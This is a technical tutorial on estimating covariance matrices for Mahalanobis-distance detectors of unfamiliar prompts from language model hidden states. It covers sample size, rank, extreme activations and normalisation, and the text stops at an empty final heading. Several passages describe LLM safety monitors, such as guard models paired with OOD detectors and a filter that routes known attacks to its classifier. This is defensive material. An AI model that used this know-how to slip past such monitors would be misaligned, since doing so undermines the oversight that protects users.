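# Covariance estimation for Mahalanobis scores on language model hidden states

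## What the Mahalanobis score measures and what it needs

The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from a point to the mean of a set of points, rescaled by how much the set varies in each direction. Developers use it to detect unfamiliar input to a language model, by comparing the model's internal activations on a new prompt with its activations on familiar ones. Such a test is useful because users send prompts outside the range that developers checked, and the model answers them anyway. When the score is large, the surrounding system has reason to abstain or to defer to a person or another model.

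Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, further trained (fine-tuned) an existing model to summarize BBC news articles, then gave it articles from CNN. The model often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". A system that recognized the CNN articles as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the articles used for fine-tuning, could have withheld that summary.

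Chatbots face the same problem when a user asks for something outside their list of intents, the requests they can handle. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, describe the usual fallback as asking a clarifying question or saying "I don't know". Safety monitoring of large language models is a newer use of the score. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, pair a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, with a detector of unfamiliar conversations, because a guard model can misjudge kinds of failure missing from its training data. They test Mahalanobis distance among other detectors. The score measures only unfamiliarity, and an unfamiliar conversation need not be harmful, so they also include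 harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

The Mahalanobis score is useful partly because it adds little computation. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the uncertainty methods that need only one output from the model and no extra training. The model already computes the activations that the score uses. If each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, one score takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for every token that passes through an 8-billion-parameter model. The method requires access to those activations, so anyone who receives only text from a commercial service can't use it.

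### Three forms of the score

At each layer, a language model computes a vector of d numbers, called the hidden state, for every input token. The model tables in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) list d as 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3,584 for Qwen2-7B and 768 for the older text encoder RoBERTa-base. A detector needs one vector h per prompt, which can be a single token's hidden state or an average over tokens.

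The reference set consists of n familiar prompts with hidden states h₁ to hₙ. Their average is the mean μ. The sample covariance Σ is a d by d matrix:

Σ = (1/n) Σⱼ (hⱼ − μ)(hⱼ − μ)ᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, and Σⱼ means a sum over the prompts. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs. The score uses the entries of the inverse Σ⁻¹, called the precision matrix, as weights.

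With one mean for all familiar prompts, the score is

M(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Kang and colleagues give this form for large language models. If familiar hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then M(h) equals twice the negative log density at h, up to a constant, so ranking prompts by score ranks them by how improbable they are.

A single Gaussian may describe the data poorly. *Rainproof* (2022), a paper on OOD detection for text generators, plots the hidden features of translation models and finds several clusters rather than one. The Mahalanobis score uses a single mean μ, so a prompt whose hidden state equals μ scores zero even if μ lies in an empty region between two clusters, far from any familiar prompt.

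Where the familiar prompts carry class labels, a second form gets around this by taking the distance to the nearest class mean:

M_class(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the mean of class c, and all classes share one covariance, estimated by pooling every prompt's deviation from its own class mean. This assumes that the classes have the same shape, though their means can differ. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced this detector for image classifiers. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) and *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) applied it to fine-tuned text encoders.

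The original argument for the shared covariance came from classification. Lee and colleagues point out that Gaussian classes with one covariance imply the same form of class probabilities as a classifier's softmax output layer, so features trained under such a layer might be Gaussian within each class. This doesn't establish that they are, and the argument gives little support for a general chat model, whose prompts have no class labels.

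The third form, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts a score fitted to a background set with its own mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

M_rel(h) = M(h) − M₀(h), where M₀(h) = (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀).

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) proposed the relative Mahalanobis score for classifiers in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They subtracted a background score, fitted to the whole training set without labels, from the nearest-class score. The 2022 summarization work had no classes, so it used the one-mean score and fitted the background to C4, a large collection of English web text. In that setup, a negative value suggests that a document is closer to the training domain than to general web text. The subtraction is meant to cancel directions in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ little, but it requires estimating two covariance matrices instead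 of one.

### The score as a sum over principal components

Written with a matrix inverse, the score hides which directions matter. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁ to v_d, the principal components, along which the reference set has variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. Inverting the matrix leaves the eigenvectors alone and turns each λᵢ into 1/λᵢ. Hence

M(h) = Σᵢ (vᵢᵀ(h − μ))² / λᵢ.

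The Mahalanobis score of a hidden state h is a sum with one term for each principal component of the covariance. Each term is the squared projection of h's deviation from the mean onto that component, divided by the variance along it. This equals the square of the number of standard deviations between h and the mean in that direction. Without the division, the sum would be the squared Euclidean distance from h to the mean.

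The weight on each component is 1/λᵢ, so the directions in which familiar prompts vary least get the largest weights. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) makes this point for vision models. If μ and Σ are exact, every term averages 1 over familiar prompts, and the whole score averages d. A component with a millionth of the first component's variance therefore contributes as much to a familiar prompt's score, on average, as the first component does.

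A two-dimensional example makes the difference from Euclidean distance concrete. Let the mean be (0, 0), let both coordinates have variance 5, and let the covariance between them be 4. The familiar points then form a long, narrow cloud. Its variance is 9 along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and 1 along the direction (1, −1). The precision matrix has 5/9 on its diagonal and −4/9 off it. Take two test points, A and B:

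| Point | Squared Euclidean distance | Score with the covariances set to zero | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 3) | 18 | 3.6 | 18/9 = 2 |
| B = (2, −2) | 8 | 1.6 | 8/1 = 8 |

Euclidean distance puts A farther out than B. The Mahalanobis score reverses the order because A lies along the length of the cloud and B lies off to its side. In two dimensions the average familiar score is 2, so A is ordinary. If the cloud is Gaussian, only 1.8% of familiar points score above B's 8. Dividing each coordinate by its own variance, as in the middle column, keeps the Euclidean order because the two variances are equal here. The reversal comes entirely from the covariance between the coordinates.

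The reweighting has helped on real features. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance worked better than Euclidean distance on image classifiers, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that it worked much better on text encoders. Both groups used models trained to classify inputs. Such training tends to pull each class into a tight cluster, so their results are weaker evidence for a general-purpose language model.

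The same weights make the score sensitive to errors in the small variances. If the reference set gave an estimated variance of 0.25 along the narrow direction instead of the true 1, B would score 32. An error of the same size along the wide direction, 8.25 instead of 9, would raise A's score only from 2 to about 2.2.

### How many numbers the covariance needs

A symmetric d by d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which is 295,296 for RoBERTa-base (d = 768) and 8,390,656 for a model with d = 4,096. At the larger size, a reference set of 1,000 prompts supplies 4,096,000 numbers, less than half the number of entries to be estimated.

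Rank, the number of independent directions in which the matrix has any variance, sets a harder limit. The n deviations from the mean add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the others, and the sample covariance has rank at most n − 1 (and never more than d). Subtracting C class means instead of one lowers the limit to n − C. With 1,000 prompts and d = 4,096, the rank is at most 999, so at least 3,097 independent directions have a variance of exactly zero. These directions span the null space, where the sum over components divides by zero, so Σ⁻¹ does not exist. An invertible sample covariance around a single mean requires at least 4,097 prompts, and reliable estimates of its smallest variances require more.

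Zhou and colleagues write their score with a pseudo-inverse, which exists for every matrix and gives null-space directions a weight of zero. This is odd for a score that weights each direction by 1/λ, where λ is the variance in that direction. The weight grows without limit as the variance shrinks, then becomes zero when the variance reaches zero.

Some published detectors have far more reference examples than dimensions, and others have fewer. For translation, Ren and colleagues (2022) fitted their Gaussians to 100,000 examples with d = 512, almost 200 examples per dimension. Talur and colleagues tried a reference set of 60 utterances with d = 768. Work on large language models can be just as short of data. *LPDS* (2026), a test of how well models hold up on harder variations of a reasoning problem, fits a one-mean score to hidden states from correctly answered variations, using about 200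 or fewer per problem.

### Measuring a detector

Setting a threshold turns the score into a detector, which rejects prompts that score at or above the threshold and accepts the rest. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar prompts that the detector rejects at a given threshold. Feng and colleagues, for instance, describe a threshold that only 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceed.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a score without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD prompt scores higher than a random familiar one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, two detectors with the same AUROC can catch quite different shares of OOD prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%.

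Many papers also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, but its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. If OOD is positive, it is the share of familiar prompts the detector flags when it flags 95% of OOD prompts. If familiar is positive, it is the share of OOD prompts the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Talur and colleagues report 38% under the first definition and 75% under the second for their detector with 60 reference utterances, which has an AUROC of 0.85.

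Results also depend on how unfamiliar the test prompts are. Far OOD prompts come from another domain or task. Near OOD prompts come from the same domain but have a new class or intent, which makes them harder to detect. In tests by Podolskiy and colleagues, one assistant had an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message".

The BBC summarizer shows how much this matters. Its developers counted news from other publishers as near OOD, and Reddit stories and dialogues as far. The one-mean score on input hidden states reached these AUROCs:

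| Test documents | Kind | One-mean score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | near | 0.651 | 0.828 |
| Newsroom (38 news publishers) | near | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| Reddit stories | far | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| ForumSum dialogues | far | 0.977 | 0.997 |
| SAMSum dialogues | far | 0.995 | 0.999 |

The relative Mahalanobis score improved detection mainly on the near out-of-distribution test sets, since there was little room for improvement on the far ones. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test set was used.

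Authors also define OOD differently. Zhou and colleagues separate semantic shift, where the input belongs to no known class, from non-semantic shift, where the class is known but the text comes from another source. They mainly count the first as OOD, so a known request in an unfamiliar style would be accepted. Whether a detector should flag such a request depends on whether the model still handles it well, which can't be determined from the distance alone.

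## Collecting and preparing the reference activations

The covariance depends on which prompts, layer and tokens a developer takes activations from. The model fixes the dimension of each activation, d, but these choices fix the number of activations, n, and determine which activations will later score as normal.

### Familiar prompts and their groups

For a small classifier, the familiar inputs are its training set, but a general-purpose language model has no usable equivalent. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that the pre-training data are enormous and usually unpublished, and that the model may still perform badly on parts of them. The developer therefore has to choose a smaller set to represent acceptable use.

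*Trust The Typical* (2026), a method for screening prompts and outputs, uses a corpus of benign prompts, so toxic and off-topic text both count as unfamiliar. *LPDS* fits only to problems the model answered correctly, so a high score means the input is far from those the model handles well, which is closer to what an abstaining system needs. This filter also leaves less data for the fit. If the model gets 60% of 1,000 prompts right, 600 remain.

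If the reference set mixes several kinds of prompt, the developer can fit one mean or several. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, fits one mean to safe prompts and another to unsafe ones, with a shared covariance, and flags an input that is far from both. A known kind of attack is close to the unsafe mean, so it is not flagged and the filter's classifier handles it. Each extra mean lowers the maximum rank of the covariance by only one.

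Estimating a separate covariance for each cluster takes much more data. Splitting 1,000 prompts into ten equal clusters leaves 100 prompts for each 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested a covariance per cluster of safe prompts, adding a constant to the diagonal (a ridge) to make each one invertible. With the smallest constant, most of the matrices were ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in their entries cause large errors in the inverse. Even with the best of four constants for each model, the AUROC was never higher than with a Euclidean distance on whitened data, which needs no covariance per cluster. The gap was under 0.01 on three of six models, but on the others the per-cluster covariances scored 0.879 against 0.914, 0.577 against 0.818, and 0.785 against 0.904. Each setting had only one run, though the two largest gaps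 seem too wide to be due to chance.

### Layer and token position

In a decoder model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can carry information about the whole prompt. Each prompt can be represented by that state or by an average over tokens, which *LPDS* and *AdaptiveGuard* use. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a hallucination detector, averages over the response tokens alone. Both options give one vector per prompt, so n is the number of prompts.

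A third option is to score every token and average the scores, which is different from scoring the average. For a prompt with m tokens, average hidden state h̄ and any fixed μ and Σ,

(1/m) Σₜ M(hₜ) = M(h̄) + (1/m) Σₜ (hₜ − h̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (hₜ − h̄).

The last term is the spread of the tokens around their average. A prompt whose tokens lie far out in opposite directions can have an ordinary average, so only the token scores will detect it. Some evidence suggests that token-level information helps detect unfamiliar inputs. *AP-OOD* (2026), which combines tokens by attention pooling, reports better detection in summarization and translation.

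The last layer, though conventional, may be a poor choice. *TrustMix* (2026), which covers convolutional networks and transformers, found that intermediate layers gave a better OOD signal in deeper networks than the last layer alone. It averages the distances computed at each chosen layer, so it needs a covariance for each layer. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead combines features from several layers using calculated weights and computes the distance in the combined space.

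### Every token as a sample

Using every token makes the sample much larger. A reference set of 1,000 prompts with 50 tokens each supplies 50,000 hidden states, well above the 4,097 needed for an invertible covariance at d = 4,096. The extra tokens raise the rank because correlated vectors are usually still linearly independent, but they improve accuracy less than the sample size suggests. Tokens from one prompt share a topic, a language and a style, and each hidden state depends on the tokens before it, so the fiftieth token of a prompt adds less information than the first token of a new one.

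Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household. Their correction is the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tokens per prompt, and ρ is the correlation, along a given direction, between two tokens of the same prompt. This correlation equals the share of the variance that lies between prompts rather than within them. The formula holds because the average of m values with variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ has variance σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m, which is D times the variance it would have if the values were independent. The effective sample size is nm/D.

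This correction is for estimating a mean. A variance is an average of squared deviations, so what matters there is the correlation between the squares, which is ρ² if the tokens are jointly Gaussian. For 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect for the mean | Effective sample for the mean | Effective sample for a variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 8,475 | 33,557 |
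| 0.3 | 15.7 | 3,185 | 9,242 |
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Taking more tokens from each prompt has diminishing returns. As the number of tokens per prompt, m, grows, the effective sample size for the mean approaches n/ρ, which is 3,333 for n = 1,000 prompts and ρ = 0.3. If the number of stored vectors is fixed, it is better to use more prompts and take fewer tokens from each.

The correlation ρ also differs by direction. It should be high along directions that encode the prompt's topic and low along directions that encode the current word. If the detector relies mostly on topic, it depends most on the directions with the smallest effective sample sizes. A developer can estimate ρ along each principal component by comparing the variance between prompts with the variance within them. Held-out tests should split the data by prompt, because having tokens from the same prompt on both sides of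 the split would make the covariance look more accurate than it is.

A covariance fitted to single tokens is also too large for averaged vectors. With ρ = 0.1, the average of 50 tokens has 11.8% of the variance of a single token, so averaged prompts would score far too low.

### Token scores and wrong answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared token scores with scores of averaged vectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using eleven datasets of summarization, question answering and multiple choice. They aimed to find wrong answers, whether or not the prompt was unfamiliar, and they scored the tokens the model generated rather than those of the prompt.

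They measured success with the prediction rejection ratio. To compute it, they rejected answers one at a time, from the highest score down, and tracked the average quality of the answers that remained. The ratio is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection, so a negative value means that rejecting by score did worse than chance.

With one averaged vector per answer, the Mahalanobis score and its relative version mostly gave results close to zero or below. They were informative only on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and even there the model's own probability for its answer did better. Scoring each token and averaging the scores gave better results on every dataset except SamSum, where the methods were about equal. The token scores usually worked best in middle layers, although for Gemma the last layer was best on SamSum and MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The scores of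 averaged vectors tended to do better in the last layer.

Token scores may do better partly because of sample size. The training set for summarization had 2,000 texts, so the covariance of averaged 4,096-dimensional Llama vectors would be singular. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because robust density estimation, which reduces the dimension before computing the distance, did no better on averaged vectors.

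Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted the mean and covariance only to tokens from good answers. On five datasets, these were answers that exactly matched the correct one. On the others, they were answers that scored above 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. This beat fitting to all answers throughout, and it raised the rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On MedQUAD, a cutoff of 0.1 let wrong answers into the reference set and a cutoff of 0.8 discarded correct ones. Both gave worse results than 0.3.

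The final method is supervised. It computes token scores at every layer, reduces them to ten principal components, and trains a linear regression to predict answer quality from them. One version adds the probability of the answer as a further input. The table gives its rejection ratios for Llama, using relative Mahalanobis scores, when the training data came from the same dataset and when they came only from other datasets:

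| Test dataset | Answer probability alone | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 |

On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, the method trained on other datasets does worse than the answer's probability alone. This is a serious weakness for detecting unfamiliar prompts, because no labeled answers exist for them.

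On every dataset except SamSum and MedQUAD, 200 to 500 training instances did only slightly worse than 2,000 to 5,000. This doesn't establish that 200 prompts are enough to estimate a covariance, because the results are for the complete supervised method, in which the regression and the answer's probability can make up for a poor covariance. The datasets also have very different numbers of tokens. The limit on answer length was 256 tokens for GSM8k and 3 for MMLU, so 200 answers could supply up to 51,200 hidden states for GSM8k but at most 600 for MMLU.

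The near-zero results for averaged vectors also don't carry over to unfamiliar prompts. The detector for the BBC summarizer used averaged vectors too, and it identified far OOD documents well. A change of domain tends to shift the average hidden state, which a wrong answer may not do.

### Dimensions with extreme values

A few coordinates of a language model's hidden states can be thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines massive activations as those with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Over 100 texts, the two values averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. The massive activations appear in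 layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30, so choosing a middle layer doesn't avoid them.

Suppose a developer collects activations for every token of 50-token prompts from this model, and only the first token of each prompt has extreme values. The larger of the two extreme dimensions then has a variance of about 128,500, while an ordinary dimension, with a standard deviation near 0.5, has a variance of about 0.25. The two extreme dimensions together account for 99% of the total variance, although the other 4,094 carry nearly all the information about the text.

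In exact arithmetic, a large scale alone does not affect the Mahalanobis score, because multiplying a coordinate by 1,000 multiplies its variance by a million, and the two cancel. But here the variance comes from mixing two kinds of token, which leaves the detector barely sensitive to unusual values from ordinary tokens in the larger dimension. That dimension has a standard deviation of 358, so if an ordinary token shifted by 5 in it, ten times its normal variation, its score would change by a few hundredths at most. Extreme dimensions also interfere with the repairs that later sections describe. A ridge set in proportion to the average variance would be far too large for the ordinary dimensions, and a method that keeps the components with the most variance would keep the extreme dimensions first.

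Averaging over tokens can make one coordinate depend almost entirely on the length of the prompt. In a prompt of m tokens, the first token contributes 2,557/m to that coordinate's average, which is 128 for 20 tokens and 13 for 200. The detector may therefore flag prompts for being short.

Models differ a good deal in this respect:

- Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found massive activations in Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B but none in OLMo-2-7B.
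- Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded values up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

Li and Subramani also counted how many principal components each layer needs to explain a given share of its variance. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, this number falls sharply in the middle layers, where very few components explain 95% of the variance, and the drop coincides with the extreme values. The number falls more gradually in Llama and Gemma. Vazhentsev and colleagues' evidence for using middle layers comes from Llama and Gemma, so it only weakly supports using a middle layer of Qwen2.5. Some narrowing in the middle layers seems to be common. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues found it in all eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they profiled in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026). The variance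 was spread much less evenly over the principal components in Qwen-3B than in Mistral-7B.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. This is enough for LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token is affected. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, Sun and colleagues also found massive activations at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". If a detector uses the last token in one of these models, its reference set could split into two groups, depending on whether the prompt ends in a period. A chat template that ends every prompt with the same token avoids this.

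Otherwise the developer can clip the affected dimensions or drop them. This should lose little information. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with their average values, the model's language modeling and accuracy hardly changed, so the exact values carry almost no information about the input. Setting the activations to zero inside the model ruined its performance, but a detector edits only a recorded copy, which doesn't affect the model. The affected dimensions are fixed for each model, so the developer needs to check each layer only once.

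A dimension with a large average is harmless if it varies little. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) describes one in the language model XLNet with an average of 180, while the other dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.77. Subtracting μ removes such an offset, but the offset does distort cosine similarity between uncentered vectors.

Extreme values can also corrupt the stored data. Owen and colleagues note that activations in Gemma 3 exceed the range of the 16-bit format float16, whose maximum is about 65,500. Larger values become infinite, and a single infinite entry makes the covariance useless. Storing the vectors in 32-bit precision prevents this overflow.

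### Scaling vectors to unit length

The overall length of a hidden state can distort the score even without extreme dimensions. If features are Gaussian in a high-dimensional space, their lengths should all be close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the total variance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that lengths varied far more than this in many image classifiers, both within and between classes. The score rose with length, so images with long feature vectors scored high whether or not they were familiar, and unfamiliar images with short vectors were mistaken for familiar ones.

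Their correction divides every vector by its length, h/‖h‖, before estimating the class means and the shared covariance, and scales each test vector the same way. It has no settings to tune. The scaling brought the features closer to a Gaussian and made the classes more alike in shape, as the shared covariance assumes. For the image model SwinV2-B, a measure of how far class variances deviate from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

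Detection improved in 41 of 44 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the average share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and the share for SwinV2-B fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. With the relative Mahalanobis score, the share fell less, from 41.8% to 38.9%. Two of the three models that got worse were trained in a way that already produced vectors of regular length, which fits the explanation.

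These results all come from image models and use class means. *Trust The Typical* also scales text embeddings to unit length, but its stated reasons are to compute cosine similarity and to remove scale differences between encoders. The case for scaling a language model's hidden states therefore rests on an analogy with image models, so a developer should fit the detector with and without scaling and compare the two on held-out prompts.

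Two features of language models affect that test. Many models end with a normalization step that already makes the lengths of hidden states similar, so scaling should have less effect after that step than in a middle layer. Extreme dimensions also need to be removed before scaling. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's hidden state has a length of about 2,970, almost all of it from two coordinates, and dividing by that length would shrink the other 4,094 coordinates to nearly zero.

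Scaling the vectors to the same length can also create a direction with a small variance that has to be estimated. The scaled vectors all lie on a sphere, and if the reference vectors are close together, the patch they cover is almost flat. The variance perpendicular to the patch is then tiny, and the Mahalanobis score gives that direction a very large weight.

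## Testing whether the sample covariance can be used

How the sample covariance fails depends on whether the number of reference prompts, n, exceeds the hidden state's dimension, d. If n is above d, the matrix has an inverse, but sampling error distorts the inverse's weights. If n is at most d, the matrix has no inverse, and the scores depend on what the software substitutes for it. Let S be the sample covariance with the usual divisor n − 1, and Σ now be the true covariance that S estimates.

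### More prompts than dimensions

Suppose the true covariance is the identity matrix, so that familiar prompts have a variance of 1 in every direction. The eigenvalues of S should then all equal 1, but they don't. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, which TU Berlin's *The Marchenko-Pastur Law* states for matrices with independent entries, they spread over the interval from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² when d and n are both large. For d = 4,096 this gives:

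| Reference prompts n | d/n | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Weights 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.009 | 3.63 | 0.28 to 111 |
| 8,192 | 0.50 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 0.34 to 11.7 |
| 40,960 | 0.10 | 0.468 | 1.73 | 0.58 to 2.1 |

Every direction should have a weight of 1, but with 8,192 reference prompts, some directions get 34 times the weight of others because the prompts happened to vary little along them. Ordinary movement in those directions then looks unusual.

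The very unequal variances of real hidden states don't reduce the problem. If the data are Gaussian, rescaling them by the true covariance turns any Σ into the identity, so the ratio of sample variance to true variance covers the same interval whatever Σ is, from 0.086 to 2.91 at n = 8,192. More data helps only if n grows faster than d. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) notes that the classical score has no error in the limit when d stays fixed and n grows, but may not be the best choice when d and n are of similar size.

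The errors also push the weights up on average. If two estimates of a variance of 1 come out at 0.5 and 1.5, their average is correct, but the weights are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. For Gaussian data and n > d + 2, Hartlap, Simon and Schneider (2006), in *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*, give the exact size of this bias:

E[S⁻¹] = (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) · Σ⁻¹

At n = 8,192 and d = 4,096 the factor is 8,191/4,094, or almost exactly 2.

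This makes new familiar prompts score higher than the prompts that fitted the detector. Let μ̂ be the reference mean. For a new familiar prompt h, the deviation h − μ̂ has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ and, for Gaussian data, is independent of S. Its average score is therefore

(1 + 1/n) · tr(E[S⁻¹]Σ) = d(1 + 1/n)(n − 1)/(n − d − 2) ≈ 8,196.

The fitting prompts' scores have a fixed sum:

Σⱼ (hⱼ − μ̂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (hⱼ − μ̂) = tr(S⁻¹ · (n − 1)S) = (n − 1)d

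The fitting prompts' scores average (n − 1)d/n, or about 4,096, whether or not the data are Gaussian. A threshold based on these scores would reject almost every new prompt. With 40,960 reference prompts the gap shrinks, with new prompts averaging 4,551 and fitting prompts 4,096. With 5,000 it grows, and the averages are 22,705 and 4,095.

Multiplying S⁻¹ by (n − d − 2)/(n − 1) removes the bias, but it rescales every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of prompts or the AUROC. *Parameter inference with estimated covariance matrices* (2015) argues that this correction also doesn't fully account for the random scatter in S⁻¹.

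That scatter is what reduces detection accuracy. Suppose OOD prompts have the same covariance as familiar ones but a mean that differs by δ. With Σ known, familiar Gaussian prompts score d on average with a standard deviation of √(2d), and the shift adds δᵀΣ⁻¹δ to the average OOD score. Replacing Σ with S multiplies the added amount by about 1/(1 − d/n), but it multiplies the standard deviation by that factor to the power 1.5. The separation between the two groups, in standard deviations of the familiar scores, is then roughly

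√(1 − d/n) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ / √(2d).

With 40,960 prompts, the detector keeps 95% of the separation that a known covariance would give. It keeps 71% with 8,192 prompts and 43% with 5,000. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright, 2011) uses a result with the same factor for Hotelling's test, taken from earlier work by Bai and Saranadasa. Hotelling's test applies the Mahalanobis distance to the difference between two group means.

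### How far away a prompt must be

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) studied the same problem by simulation in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. They drew n training points and n test points from a Gaussian with d uncorrelated variables of variance 1, fitted the Mahalanobis distance to the training points, and added OOD points whose mean was a distance r away.

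They concluded that at d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, the detector misses OOD points with a Mahalanobis distance below about 62. With n = 20,000, the limit fell to about 50. Both limits are roughly the top of the range of distances for familiar test points. The scores used here are the squares of these distances.

The drop from 62 to 50 overstates the benefit of more data, because the bias in S⁻¹ inflates all distances at the smaller n. Familiar test points have an average distance of about 58 at n = 5,000 and 47 at n = 20,000. For a fairer comparison, we can use the formula above to find the true shift r at which the average OOD point reaches the limit. That shift is about 17.5 with 5,000 points, 15.8 with 20,000, and 15.4 if the covariance were known exactly. For d = 4,096, the same calculation gives 21.9 with 8,192 prompts and 18.9 with 40,960. Small shifts are therefore hard to detect in high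 dimensions even without estimation error, because random variation in thousands of directions adds up.

The simulation at r = 8 leads to the same conclusion. Maciejewski and colleagues measured separation with Welch's t statistic, which rose from 39 at n = 5,000 to 154 at n = 50,000. But a t statistic grows with the number of test points, and the test set grew along with the training set. Dividing by √(n/2) corrects for this and gives separations of 0.78 and 0.97 standard deviations, close to what the formula predicts. These correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.75, and a known covariance would reach only about 0.76. At r = 32, familiar and OOD points were far apart even with the smaller training set.

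They also tried the minimum covariance determinant, an estimator meant to resist outliers. It widened the gap between training and test distances, even with more than five points per dimension, so it is a poor way to compensate for a small reference set.

On real image features, estimation error turned out not to be the main problem. Maciejewski and colleagues tested two image classifiers: ResNet-101 (d = 2,048), trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and DenseNet-169 (d = 1,664), trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. They compared four distances to the nearest class mean. The diagonal version keeps each coordinate's variance and sets the covariances to zero. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The AUROCs were:

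| Familiar images | OOD images | Euclidean | Diagonal | One shared covariance | One covariance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.694 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.813 |

The shared covariance did worst in both tests where one CIFAR dataset served as OOD data for the other, even though it was estimated from the most data. Each model had 50,000 training images, so d/n was at most about 0.04, and estimation error should have reduced the separation by only about 2%. The classes may differ in shape, which would violate the shared-covariance assumption. Separate covariances did better on these tests despite having far fewer images each, which supports this explanation. But Euclidean distance did better than either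 covariance method, so the directions with small variances may also have carried little useful information. The results suggest that a well-estimated covariance can still make a poor detector. They can't settle which distance is best, because there was only one trained network per dataset, and Maciejewski and colleagues don't claim that they do.

### No more prompts than dimensions

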